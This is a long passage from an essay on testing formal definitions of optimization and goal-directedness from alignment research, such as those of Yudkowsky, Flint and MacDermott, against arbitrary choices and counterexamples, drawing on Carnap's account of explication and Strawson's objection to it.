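If we divide by the gap between the values of the best and worst actions, the deviation stays the same when we add a constant to all the values or multiply them all by a positive number. It no longer depends on the zero point, but it now depends on the worst available action, even if the system never takes that action. Suppose the system chooses an action worth 8 when the only other action is worth 10. The gap is 2, so the deviation is 1. If a third action worth −90 becomes available, the gap grows to 100 and the deviation for the same choice drops to 2/100.

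Shimi had pointed out several free choices himself. The trained policy has to beat random behavior by some factor, and he had no idea how to set it. His correction for goals that are easy to reach by accident uses a threshold he couldn't yet justify. Handling a system that never reaches the goal requires an arbitrary time limit. When authors leave such numbers open, readers can see which ones to vary to check whether any verdict changes.

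Shimi first replied that he had no argument that the numbers were literally sufficient, but he thought claiming so was still productive because it raised more definite questions. After a private conversation, he said he agreed with Wentworth and began looking for arguments that would leave only one solution. Wentworth accepted that proxies may sometimes be good enough for studying a question about goals. He denied only that they adequately formalize the intuitive properties.

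### Counting outcomes

The formula for optimization power in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) is simpler and has fewer places where arbitrary choices could enter. The problem is in how it uses the share of outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred.

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel. It can leave the parcel in any of seven rooms, which we rank by how close they are to the recipient, or lose it, which we rank last. If the robot leaves the parcel in the second-best room, two of the eight outcomes are at least this good, so the score is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits.

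Suppose we now list nine different places where the robot could have lost the parcel. There are then sixteen outcomes, and the score is −log₂(2/16) = 3 bits, although the robot has done nothing differently. If we go back to eight outcomes and divide the best room into nine spots instead, ten of the sixteen outcomes are at least as good as the second-best room, and the score is about 0.7 bits. The robot looks more powerful when we list failures in more detail and less powerful when we list successes in more detail.

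A reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure seemed to be "more a function of the size of the problem space than anything else". Finding the best of eight options scores at most 3 bits, while finding the best of 1,024 scores 10, even if that option is already labeled as the best.

Yudkowsky partly answered this by asking for a *measure* on the outcomes, a rule that gives each one a weight. He mentioned counting only as a simple option for finite cases. If the nine ways of losing the parcel split the weight that "lost" had before, the score stays at 2 bits. He also described the weights as the probabilities the outcomes would have without optimization.

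Matt MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit with a *default distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent doesn't act or takes some default action. A score of 2 bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a default probability of one in four. This solves the splitting problem, since the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole.

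But we now have to choose the default. If the default is a robot that wanders at random and is equally likely to produce each of the eight outcomes, the score is 2 bits. If it is last year's robot, which reached one of the two best rooms half the time, the score is 1 bit. If it is a robot that is switched off, the parcel never reaches either room, so the default probability is zero and the score is infinite.

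People often choose a baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that when they call a machine unintelligent, they presume a base level of human ability. In a chess position with 32 legal moves and one good capture, a machine that finds the capture scores 5 bits against random play. Against a casual player who would find it half the time, the machine scores 1 bit, and most spectators will not be impressed.

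A commenter on MacDermott's post called finding the default distribution "the entire problem". The commenter's example was getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. We can say that tacos are less likely by default in the desert, but to know how much less likely, we already have to know much of what makes one task harder than another, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

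### What could fix the choice

The intended use of the measure sometimes determines which default to use. If we want to know whether a new robot is worth buying, the obvious default is last year's robot. If we want to know whether anything was steering the parcel, the default should be the probabilities that would hold if nothing were steering it.

This second use creates another difficulty for Yudkowsky's formula. He says that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes that produce them. Another reader replied that evidence depends on how likely the exact event is with an optimizer compared to how likely it is without one. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe an outcome of 10 bits. An outcome that good would rarely happen by chance, but it is still evidence against an optimizer. So if we want to measure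 evidence, we have reason to prefer a ratio of these two probabilities to Yudkowsky's formula.

Another idea is to take the default from mathematics, by giving simple outcomes more weight than complicated ones. The usual measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an outcome. That length depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths differ by at most some constant, which matters little when the programs are very long. But if the constant is 1,000 bits, two outcomes with shortest programs of 50 and 80 bits in one language may rank in the opposite order in the other.

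Hibbard (2008) found this difficulty in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which scores an agent across many environments and gives simpler ones more weight. He showed that the measure is biased unless we restrict the choice of *universal Turing machine*, the idealized computer that runs the environments' programs. Otherwise somebody could choose a machine on which their favorite environments have very short programs and so count as simple.

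We could also accept that the score is always relative to a default and require people to state theirs. This is often good enough, just as it is for speed, which is also relative to a frame of reference. Two robots with the same task and the same default have comparable scores. However, the ranking we put in already tells us which outcomes are better. Whatever weights we use, a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one, because every outcome that matches or beats the better one also beats the worse one. The formula adds the number of bits, which depends on the default. Comparing the chess program with the beaver therefore requires two defaults and some reason to think that they match.

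### Bringing in utilities

Yudkowsky's formula for optimization power uses only the order of the outcomes, and MacDermott wanted to take account of how much better one is than another. He thought achieving the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. The formula gives about 0.6 bits in both cases if the three outcomes are equally likely by default.

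Utilities also involve arbitrary choices. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem fixes a utility function only up to its zero point and unit, so the utilities 0, 9 and 10 describe the same preferences as 100, 190 and 200. A measure of optimization should give the same answer for both. MEG does, but one of Wentworth's own constructions doesn't. He showed how to translate any utility function into a probability distribution, so that maximizing expected utility becomes the same as minimizing a description length in bits. MacDermott worked out that an action's extra "bits" then equal its extra expected utility. An action that raises expected utility from 3 to 5 gains 2 bits, but if we multiply all the utilities by 10, it gains 20.

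MacDermott also tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome. His formula is minus the logarithm of the fraction of default expected utility, measured this way, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result no longer depends on the utility function's zero point or unit. With utilities of 0, 9 and 10, all equally likely by default, achieving the best outcome gives −log₂(10/19), or about 0.9 bits.

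But the worst outcome does affect the score, even if it cannot happen. If we add an imaginary outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero, the three real outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,009 and 1,010 measured from the new minimum, and the score becomes −log₂(1,010/3,019), or about 1.6 bits. MacDermott noticed this sensitivity and rejected the formula, although he described the effect as pushing the score arbitrarily low. In fact, as the imaginary outcome gets worse, the score rises toward the one we get from the ranking alone. The formula also fails on the case he began with. The worst of three outcomes contributes nothing to the total, so the other two account for all of it and the second best always scores zero.

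Later that year MacDermott and a collaborator wrote down six formal requirements. For example, the measure should not depend on the zero point or unit of the utility function, should rise whenever expected utility rises, and should be zero when expected utility doesn't change. They proved that the only measures meeting all six are the change in expected utility from the default, divided by some unit. The requirements don't determine that unit. Suppose again that tea has utility 3, coffee 2 and nothing to drink 0, and that calling the waiter raises a customer's expected utility from 1 to 2.5. If the unit is the difference between tea and coffee, the measure is 1.5. If it is the difference between tea and nothing, the measure is 0.5. The definition therefore still contains an arbitrary choice, and it is mostly a new name for a change in expected utility.

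### Where the test itself falls short

Wentworth holds up mutual information as a model of a definition without free choices, but it is well known to ignore how hard the information is to extract. Suppose a secret *X* is a random 128-bit number, and a visible signal *Y* is computed from *X* by a function that is easy to run, never gives two numbers the same result, and is believed to be infeasible to reverse. *Y* determines *X*, so by Shannon's measure they share all 128 bits. But the secret is safe in practice, because an attacker who tried a billion billion possibilities every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

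Correlation misses real leaks. The colonel in the fable would still be safe if he insisted on zero mutual information, but he would have to reject most encryption in use today, because mutual information also counts leaks that nobody can exploit.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace this problem to an assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. They give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games from their rules, without human data. The rules and the training method are short, so classical theories imply that the trained system contains hardly any information, yet it plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues propose separating what looks random to an observer with limited computing power from the structure that observer can learn. They call the amount of learnable structure *epiplexity*. Roughly, it is the information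 in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a fixed limit on computation.

Their measure has a parameter that Shannon's formula leaves out, the codebreaker's budget. Anybody protecting a real message has to make some assumption about that budget, so the parameter comes from the application and is much less worrying than one the author made up. A strict reader of Wentworth's test might still count the extra parameter as a step backward.

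The reasons can also single out a formula that measures the wrong concept. Suppose we have to guess a number from 1 to 10, and the penalty for an error is its square. Learning whether the number is odd or even gives us 1 bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5. With no information, the best guess has an average penalty of 8.25. Knowing whether the number is odd or even reduces this only to 8, while knowing whether it is above 5 reduces it to 2. Shannon's argument picks out the right formula for the length of messages, but measuring how useful a fact is for this guess requires a different one. We can't detect this mistake from the formula's uniqueness. Wentworth allows that the intuition may sometimes be wrong instead.

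A uniqueness proof can also cover only the part of a formula that nobody disputes. Suppose a score for optimization must depend only on the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, never rise as that share grows, add up across unrelated tasks, and equal 1 when the share is one half. Only −log₂ of the share meets these conditions. For example, shares of 1/4 and 1/8 on two unrelated tasks score 2 and 3, and the combined share of 1/32 scores 5. This is a good argument for the logarithm, but it takes the share as given, so it doesn't help us decide whether the parcel had eight possible outcomes or sixteen. Readers should check which quantities a uniqueness theorem takes as given.

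A formula that fails the test may pass it later, once someone finds a reason for the choice. A reader of Wentworth's post offered variance, the average squared distance from the mean, as an example of an arbitrary measure of spread, since we could average the distances without squaring them. Others answered that variances add up when we add independent quantities. A coin that pays 1 or −1 has a variance of 1, and two such coins together pay −2, 0, 0 or 2, with a variance of 2. The average unsquared distance is 1 for one coin and still 1 for two. When we add up a great many independent quantities of the same kind, the spread of the total depends on their variance and on no other measure of their spread. Anyone who needs to predict the spread of a sum therefore has a reason to square the distances, even though squaring looks arbitrary if we only want a number that grows with spread.

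## Testing the definition against counterexamples

Even a formula without arbitrary choices can give the wrong answer in a particular case, so the next check is to look for counterexamples, such as a clear non-optimizer that satisfies the definition. Most definitions have some, so finding one rarely settles whether the definition removes the confusion or only renames it, and we learn more from how the definition's supporters reply.

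Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system is a good one to practice on because readers have objected to it on many grounds since he published *The ground of optimization* in 2020. He answered several of these objections.

### Flint's definition

Flint argues that a team of builders resembles a program that solves an optimization problem because both recover from interference. If somebody knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again. If somebody overwrites a program's current estimate while it is computing the square root of two, the program continues from the new number and still approaches the right answer.

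His definition has four parts. The system is physically closed, so it includes the builders as well as the bricks. It has a broad *basin of attraction*, the set of configurations from which it tends to move toward a set of target configurations. The target set is small compared with the basin, and the system still moves toward it after a disturbance.

Because the system is closed, we don't have to say which part of it does the optimizing. A tree, for example, grows to full size from a seed or a sapling and replaces lost branches, but Flint sees no part of it that optimizes the rest.

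Suppose a system has sixteen states. In states 2 to 12, it moves to the next lower number, and in state 1 it stays there. States 13 to 16 form a separate loop. The basin is states 1 to 12, and the target set is state 1. If we push the system from state 4 to state 9, it still reaches state 1, but in eight steps instead of three. If we push it to state 14, it never reaches state 1.

A second system has the same twelve-state basin, but it falls from 12 to 11 to 10 and then circles through states 10 to 1 forever. A push to a random state leaves either system in its basin twelve times out of sixteen, so they recover equally well. But the first system narrows twelve states to one, which is about 3.6 bits, while the second narrows twelve to ten, about 0.26 bits. Flint told a reader that we can measure the degree of optimization by comparing the size of the basin with the size of the set it flows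 into. He gave no cut-off, but the first system is a fairly clear case of optimization and the second is a very weak one at best.

Another reader noticed that this comparison depends on how we describe the system. Suppose we add ten switches to the first system, and each one returns to "off" at every step. The basin now has 12 × 1,024 states and the target is still a single state, so the score rises to about 13.6 bits. Few people would say the switches made the system a much stronger optimizer.

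### A ball in a bowl

A ball settling in a bowl satisfies the definition. Flint accepts this and puts the ball at the weak end of a scale. A barrier in the ball's path would stop it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system recover from more kinds of disturbance, since the robot would lift the ball over the barrier. The system also becomes fragile in a new way, because changing one bit of the robot's memory may disable the robot.

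Flint also asks how *retargetable* a system is, meaning whether a tiny change would give it a different target. This suggests a difference between the ball and the thermostat, which people disagreed about before seeing any formula. Turning the thermostat's dial makes the room settle at 22 degrees instead of 19, but no tiny change makes the ball settle halfway up the bowl. Both are optimizing systems under Flint's definition, but retargetability gives us a reason to treat them differently.

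Flint's definition also covers a galaxy with a large black hole added. Ramana Kumar, an AI researcher, suggested the example, and Flint agreed that this is an optimizing system because the galaxy's matter tends to fall into the black hole. He added that for this reason his definition wasn't yet a good definition of agency.

### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan argued against definitions that compare what happens with what would have happened if a system were absent or acted randomly. His main examples are his own liver and a bottle cap, an example he credits to Abram Demski.

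Suppose an open bottle keeps its water for a month one time in sixteen, while a capped bottle almost always does. With the open bottle as the default, keeping the water counts as 4 bits of optimization, even though the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

Flint's definition excludes the cap because the cap can't bring back a water molecule placed outside the bottle. The water stays where it is, so the target set is as large as the basin. A reader at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory objected that Flint had chosen the basin to suit his answer. She imagined a cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually collect inside the bottle. This is an optimizing system if we draw the basin around the room, but not if we draw it around the bottle.

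We can answer her by always using the largest basin that the system's behavior allows. The ordinary cap still fails and the one-way cap passes. This seems right, because the one-way cap does gather the water.

A different reader found a more troublesome case, a hypothetical AI that guards a chess set. It wants to keep the pieces in position for as long as possible, but stops trying once anybody moves one. Every configuration from which it succeeds is already a target configuration, so the definition classifies it the same way as the bottle cap, even if it can outwit burglars. If we chose a narrower target, such as the pieces in position and no burglar in the house, the guard would pass, but only because we had worked out what it was doing before we applied the definition.

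The liver is a problem for a different reason. Filan's bank balance is much higher than it would be without his liver, because he would die and earn nothing, but it still seems wrong to call the liver an optimizer of his bank balance. Flint replied that we should ask only about the whole system of person and economy, just as we don't ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Filan thinks the question about the liver does have an answer. He accepts that the liver optimizes something, because it keeps conditions in the body stable, and denies only that it optimizes his income.

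Filan also wanted a definition that people could apply to a program's source code without running it, since the program might be dangerous to run. Flint's definition is about where a system goes from many starting points, so it doesn't show how to do this. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that as far as he knew nobody had produced such a definition.

The later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives a counterexample of the opposite kind. A good amateur is playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to him, the master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or dies. Removing the amateur would make his side more likely to win, but he isn't trying to lose. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker. The definition does avoid implying that the amateur is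 trying to lose, but it describes the room as a whole, so it doesn't identify him as the one optimizing while Shin stands idle.

### A solver that works in one pass

Suppose we want the value of *x* that makes *x*² − 6*x* + 10 smallest. *Gradient descent* starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it downhill. If each step is a quarter of the slope, a guess of 0 becomes 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and so on toward 3. If somebody changes 2.25 to 100, the next guesses are 51.5 and 27.25, and the distance from 3 keeps halving.

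Another program finds the answer in one pass. It computes the slope, 2*x* − 6, sets it to zero and prints 3. If somebody changes the 6 to an 8 halfway through, it prints 4 and nothing corrects the mistake. One reader's biggest objection to Flint's definition was that it seems to exclude this program, which clearly optimizes in the mathematical sense.

Flint first replied that practical methods are nearly always iterative, even for problems like linear equations. This overstates the case, because standard software solves many linear equations with a version of Gaussian elimination, which finishes in a fixed number of steps. He also conceded that one-pass methods count as optimization in any normal use of the term, and that his definition doesn't quite match that use. He was interested in processes that keep driving the world toward a target despite interference, and thought "optimizing system"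 was a close enough name for them.

The objector still thought it would be surprising if a definition of optimization needed time, since neither the mathematical problem nor the ordinary idea of making something large involves it. A program might also test a thousand options at once and pick the best, without improving anything step by step.

Another reader tried to show that the solver does satisfy the definition. Before the solver runs, the memory cell for the answer may contain any number, and afterwards it contains 3, so many starting states lead to one. The objector replied that, by this reasoning, every deterministic program with some output is an optimizer, and the other reader more or less agreed. A program that always prints 7 would qualify. The definition therefore excludes the solver if we leave the memory cell out of the starting state, but almost every program satisfies it if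 we include the cell.

### Death and rising entropy

Living things die from almost any starting condition, and disturbing them can't prevent this for long. Closed systems tend toward higher *entropy*, which roughly means that their matter and energy spread out. Neither process seems like optimization. Flint excludes rising entropy because its target set is not small. Nearly all possible arrangements of the universe's particles are already close to maximum entropy, so reaching one of them barely narrows the possibilities. The same reasoning excludes death, since there are vastly more ways to arrange a mouse's atoms into a dead mouse, or into dust, than into a live one.

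This is a good answer, but it depends on what we count. If we lay out 1,000 coins heads up and keep tossing one chosen at random, there will eventually almost always be between 450 and 550 heads. About 99.9% of possible sequences of heads and tails fall in this range, so the narrowing is only about 0.002 bits. If we count possible numbers of heads instead, 101 out of 1,001 fall in the range, a narrowing of about 3.3 bits. A reader made a similar point about a metal bar whose temperature evens out. We usually describe a bar by its temperatures and not by the motion of each atom, and described that way, it moves from a great many states to very few.

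Counting every atom's exact state causes the opposite problem. Entropy doesn't fall in a closed system, so the system can't shrink a large set of exact states into a small one. When the ball settles in the bowl, its position becomes predictable, but its energy turns into heat and the molecules around it move more randomly. Another reader gave the example of a mushroom growing in a sealed box of dirt and air. The target looks small only if we ignore most of the details. Flint's definition requires a closed system and a small target set, and a physical system can meet both requirements only after we decide which details to ignore.

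Flint himself discusses a related difficulty. Any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays, so strictly speaking nothing is an optimizing system. He suggests assuming an outside power source, or saying that a system optimizes up to some time *T*.

### Choosing the target afterwards

We can always look at where some billiard balls came to rest and call that their target. Flint's definition convincingly excludes this case because it requires a system to keep heading for the same target after a disturbance. If we move one ball while the others are still rolling, they will probably stop somewhere else.

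A more careful cheat could run the table from a thousand starting positions and call the thousand final arrangements the target set. That set is tiny compared with all possible arrangements, and every run so far ended in it. Trying some new starting positions would expose the cheat. People should therefore name the target before running the table, or at least test it on runs they didn't use to choose it.

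A definition can still give surprising results when the target is named first. Flint says a satellite isn't an optimizing system because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. The reader at Johns Hopkins replied that drag gradually brings satellites down, so a satellite is an optimizing system whose target is burnt debris on the ground. This result is odd but acceptable if optimization is always relative to a target.

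A more worrying problem is that Flint doesn't say exactly what it means to move toward a target. If passing through the target is enough, our second sixteen-state system would count as moving toward both state 7 and state 3, because it visits each of them from everywhere in the basin. A clock would likewise count as optimizing for seven o'clock. We can exclude these cases by requiring the system to stay in the target set once it gets there.

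### What the reviews said

Rohin Shah wrote in his AI alignment newsletter that the essay's definition seemed significantly better than any previous attempt. He liked that it doesn't require separating an agent from its environment. But he found that it couldn't easily express whether an AI is *trying* to do what its operator wants, because it leaves out motivation.

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Flint's essay for LessWrong's *2020 Review*, was more critical. She argued that the requirement about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin after a disturbance will by definition head for the target. This is correct for a single push, as our first system shows, but not for pushes that never stop. If somebody returns that system to state 12 after every step, it stays in its basin and never reaches state 1.

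Without the extra requirement, Kosoy said, an optimizing system is just a system with an attractor, a standard idea in dynamical systems. Flint had acknowledged the connection. Kosoy's main complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If we ignore this and study "optimization risks", we have to put pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as AI, although they need very different solutions.

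She and other readers also wanted the definition to allow degrees of success instead of requiring a fixed target. Somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible has no final state to reach, because there is always a higher speed. Flint agreed that his definition can't handle this case. But he worried about replacing the target set with a ranking of states, because for any system we can find some ranking that it climbs. The definition would then fit every system, which is also the problem with defining an optimizer as something that "maximizes some utility function".

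### Flint's definition in the Game of Life

One way to test a vague definition is to make it exact in a small world. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), Krakovna and Kumar tried this with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

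They call a starting pattern *robust* for a target within a set of surroundings if the board eventually reaches the target whichever of those surroundings we place the pattern in. The surroundings act as disturbances. For example, they may contain a *glider*, a small pattern that travels across the board and later hits the original pattern. The basin is the largest set of surroundings within which the pattern is robust, much like the answer we gave about the one-way cap.

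They matched several of Flint's examples with patterns in the game:

| Flint's example | Pattern in the game | What the pattern does | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block | Stays as it is until something hits it | No |
| Satellite | Glider | Doesn't return to its path after a collision | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Absorbs approaching gliders and ends up alone | Yes |
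| Ball with a robot | Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Would search for other patterns to absorb | Yes |

They originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system too, because a few scattered cells added to it die and leave it empty again. They then noticed that stray cells also die in the empty areas around any finite pattern, so by this standard every finite pattern would be an optimizing system. They withdrew the example because this result was "not very interesting".

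Their table has the same problem. If a block shares the board with one distant live cell, the cell dies at the next step and leaves the block alone, just as an eater ends up alone after absorbing a glider. So the block is robust for a one-state target within infinitely many surroundings. To exclude it, we have to say that scattered cells are a less serious disturbance than gliders. Vika and Kumar did not specify how to measure the sizes of these sets. They considered counting patterns, counting live cells and measuring complexity, but found no clearly correct choice.

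They also defined retargetability exactly, which led them to suggest that being easy to retarget may make a system less robust. A pattern that works as a computer can pursue a new target if we change its input, but its surroundings could also change its input and make it miss the original target. They asked for theorems about this possibility, which would have been much harder to notice with an informal definition.

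### Four ways to reply

In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos used an imaginary classroom discussion about polyhedra (solids with flat faces) to examine replies to counterexamples. By Euler's formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One reply, which Lakatos called "monster-barring", is that the hollow cube is a monster and not a real polyhedron, so it doesn't count.

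We could also restrict the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This is safe but excludes too much, because an L-shaped block has a dent and still gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. A better response is to return to the proof, which removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat, as if it were rubber. This works for the L-shaped block but not for the hollow cube, whose surface is in two separate pieces. The proof therefore shows us why the formula fails for the hollow cube and lets us tell which other solids it holds for.

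People make similar replies about optimization. Some accept a definition's surprising implication and give a reason. Flint, for example, counts the ball as a weak optimizer because it recovers from only a few kinds of disturbance. The reason is essential, because anyone can protect any definition by accepting whatever it implies.

Others revise the definition. Flint's time limit is a modest revision because it affects every system in the same way. Revisions are less convincing when each one fixes only the latest problem. A commenter on Filan's post suggested a bottle cap is merely "downstream" from an optimizer, the person who designed it, and proposed a test for this based on what would happen without the cap. Filan answered that by this test natural selection would be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter then added a condition about causes and expected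 more conditions to follow.

A supporter may also narrow the claim, as Flint did when he admitted that his definition doesn't cover everything people call optimization. The narrower claim leaves out some cases but keeps his concern with correcting errors. That concern also applies to methods he hadn't discussed, since we can change a number while any program is running and see whether the program recovers.

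The last reply is to declare that the case doesn't count. When Shah used Flint's definition to describe AI systems, he limited it to "interesting" tasks, such as building a chair, and excluded tasks like getting air molecules into one particular arrangement. This was reasonable in a quick sketch, but we can only decide whether a new task is "interesting" by consulting our intuition. Withdrawing the empty board because the result was uninteresting has the same weakness. The formal definition still applies to the board, and nobody has said which part of the definition should change.

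We can tell a good reply from a decree by applying the stated reason to a case the author didn't have in mind. If the reason implies a definite answer, and that answer could have counted against the author's definition, the reply is evidence of understanding. Accepting, revising and narrowing can all pass this test, but a decree can't because it gives no reason to apply.

### Why familiar cases are weak evidence

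Flint's essay appeared two years after Filan's post and discusses the bottle cap and the liver. Anyone who writes a definition with a list of hard cases at hand will revise it until it handles most of them. Even a bad definition can pass such a test, just as a curve with enough parameters can fit any small set of points.

Suppose a good definition passes every case, and a bad one passes a familiar case 95% of the time and a new case half the time. Passing five familiar cases multiplies the odds that the definition is good by only about 1.3, while passing five new cases multiplies them by 32. The percentages are invented, and real cases are rarely independent, but the difference would still be large with other plausible numbers.

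New cases are not hard to make. We can keep a system's behavior and change what we count, as with the coins, or keep the target and change the mechanism, as with the AI guarding the chess set. Flint's definition does fairly well on another new case, the amateur with a Go master behind him. It does worse on the coins and the chess guard, where we can't get a sensible answer until we have chosen the right description of the system ourselves.

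## Deciding what to do when the definition and the intuition disagree

When a definition gives an unexpected answer, the right response is sometimes to reject the definition and sometimes to correct the intuition. Cantor's definition implies that there are as many square numbers as natural numbers, and mathematicians came to accept this despite a strong intuition against it. Flint's definition puts an AI that can outwit burglars in the same class as a bottle cap, and here the definition seems to be at fault.

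Neither the definition nor the intuition can take priority every time they disagree. If we always trusted our intuition, we could never learn anything from a definition about a case we felt sure of. We can't always trust the definition either, because then no counterexample could count against it.

### Carnap's account of explication

Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of this choice in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with an exact one for some purpose. As Brun (2015) explains in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, Carnap divided the work into two steps. We first clarify the old concept informally, for example by describing cases where it clearly does or doesn't apply. We then state explicit rules for the new concept, in the terms of the theory that will use it.

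Carnap judged the new concept by four criteria, each a matter of degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most of the cases that matter. It should be exact, and it should be fruitful, meaning useful for stating many general laws or theorems. Last, it should be simple, though he cared about this mainly when two candidates did about equally well otherwise.

One of Carnap's examples is the everyday concept of a fish, which serves fishmongers well and used to include whales. Biologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap called *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water (though this definition also covers sea turtles). The new concept clearly excludes whales, which people had clearly counted as fish. Carnap accepted this loss of similarity because biologists can state more general truths about cod and herring if they leave whales out. Brun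 points out that *piscis* needn't be less vague than "fish", because its advantage is its fruitfulness.

Carnap's other main example is temperature. An object that feels warmer than another usually has a higher temperature, but not always. In a cool room, a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one, although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Physicists trust the thermometer because temperature appears in simple laws. For example, heating gas in a rigid sealed container from 300 to 600 kelvins roughly doubles its pressure, a law nobody could state using only "warm" and "warmer".

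How closely a definition must match the intuitive concept depends on its purpose. The botanical definition of a berry includes bananas and aubergines but excludes strawberries. Brun says a cook could fairly complain that the botanist has changed the subject, but this only means the definition is unsuitable for cooking. Botanists can still use it while cooks keep the old concept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* emphasizes that Carnap didn't think a vague concept has one correct replacement. For example, the mathematicians Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann identified the number two with different sets. Arithmetic works with either set, although they can't both be what "two" meant all along.

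Carnap's idea of fruitfulness is too narrow for some subjects. In 2006, after discovering Eris, an object more massive than Pluto, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, observes that this definition was useful because it gave astronomers a principled way to classify objects, not because it appears in any law. He suggests judging fruitfulness by whether a definition serves the researchers' goals. This standard also keeps us from calling an empty score such as Opt(*s*) fruitful just because we can prove endless theorems about it.

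### Strawson's objection

In 1963, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication, which replaces an everyday concept with a more precise one, can't resolve philosophical puzzles about the original concept. He wrote that this is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

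Pinder explains the objection with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and we have no reason to trust one person over the other. It seems to follow that the plate is neither warm nor cold, and has no property of that kind. If we replace "warm" with "has a high temperature", the argument fails, because a thermometer can show that Luke is mistaken. But we still don't know what was wrong with the original argument. Strawson thinks a solution must identify the faulty step and explain why it looked sound.

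In this case, physics can supply much of the missing explanation. Skin responds to the flow of heat as well as to temperature, so a plate can feel warm to someone who has just been holding ice and cold to someone who has just been holding a hot mug. The metal spoon feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. But these explanations describe how the old concept relates to the new one, and we can't derive them from the definition of temperature alone. Strawson similarly thought that when a replacement stays close to the original concept, most of the clarification comes from the remarks connecting the two.

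Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. He argued that a bacteriologist who cuts her samples with a microtome, an instrument for making very thin slices, isn't evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends explication, answered that the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's reader does want to understand ordinary language.

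Maher's own defense is better. To find out whether a vague statement is true, we can make its terms exact, prove or disprove the exact version, and then translate the proof back into ordinary words to see whether it still convinces us. Maher applied this to the obvious-sounding claim that seeing something that is both F and G always supports the law "All F are G". The claim can fail when we have background knowledge. A man who is 8 feet 11 inches tall fits the law that all people are under 9 feet tall, but meeting him makes us less confident in it because of what we already know about human height. Maher argued, using an exact definition of support, that the claim is false even without any background evidence.

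As Pinder points out, Maher's method requires us to keep the old concept while we study the new one. Strawson's objection is strongest against people who discard the old concept and then claim the puzzle is gone.

Researchers can also measure how similar a definition is to the ordinary concept instead of relying on their own intuitions. In an experiment that Pinder describes, Jonah Schupbach told participants how many black and white balls two urns contained, then drew balls from one urn without saying which. After each draw, participants rated how well "the balls are coming from urn A" and "the balls are coming from urn B" explained the results so far. Schupbach compared their ratings with several formulas for explanatory power and found that one came closest on average. Such evidence can show that a formula departs from what people think, but it can't show which of the two should change,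 since people can share a mistaken view, as sailors once did in thinking that whales were fish.

### Two answers from alignment research

Wentworth starts from the intuitive concept. He says that if a formula lacks a property we expected, either the formula fails to capture the concept or our expectation was wrong. If our expectation was wrong, we should be able to translate the mathematics back into an intuitive example that shows the mistake.

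Someone may expect two clues that are useless separately to be useless together. Suppose we toss two fair coins, and the secret is whether they match. Seeing one coin tells us nothing about the secret, so the mutual information between either coin and the secret is 0 bits. Seeing both coins reveals the secret, so the mutual information between the pair and the secret is 1 bit. This contradicts the expectation, and a person who has never heard of mutual information can see from the coins why the formula is right.

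Shimi's measure of goal-directedness fails the same test because its score changes when we add a constant to all the action values, and no example could make that reasonable.

Shimi is closer to Carnap because he puts the application first, so he and Wentworth may disagree about a definition that serves its purpose but misses part of the concept. Flint's definition seems to exclude a program that finds the lowest point of a curve in one pass. By Wentworth's standard, this is a gap unless someone can show that the program doesn't optimize. Shimi could accept the gap if we only wanted to predict which systems recover from interference, but not if we were looking for every program that can find good solutions.

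Wentworth's standard is safer when we don't yet know where people will use the definition. They will apply it wherever they would have applied the old word, so any unexplained difference may mislead them. If the use is narrow and stated in advance, Shimi's standard avoids a lot of unnecessary work.

### When one concept becomes two

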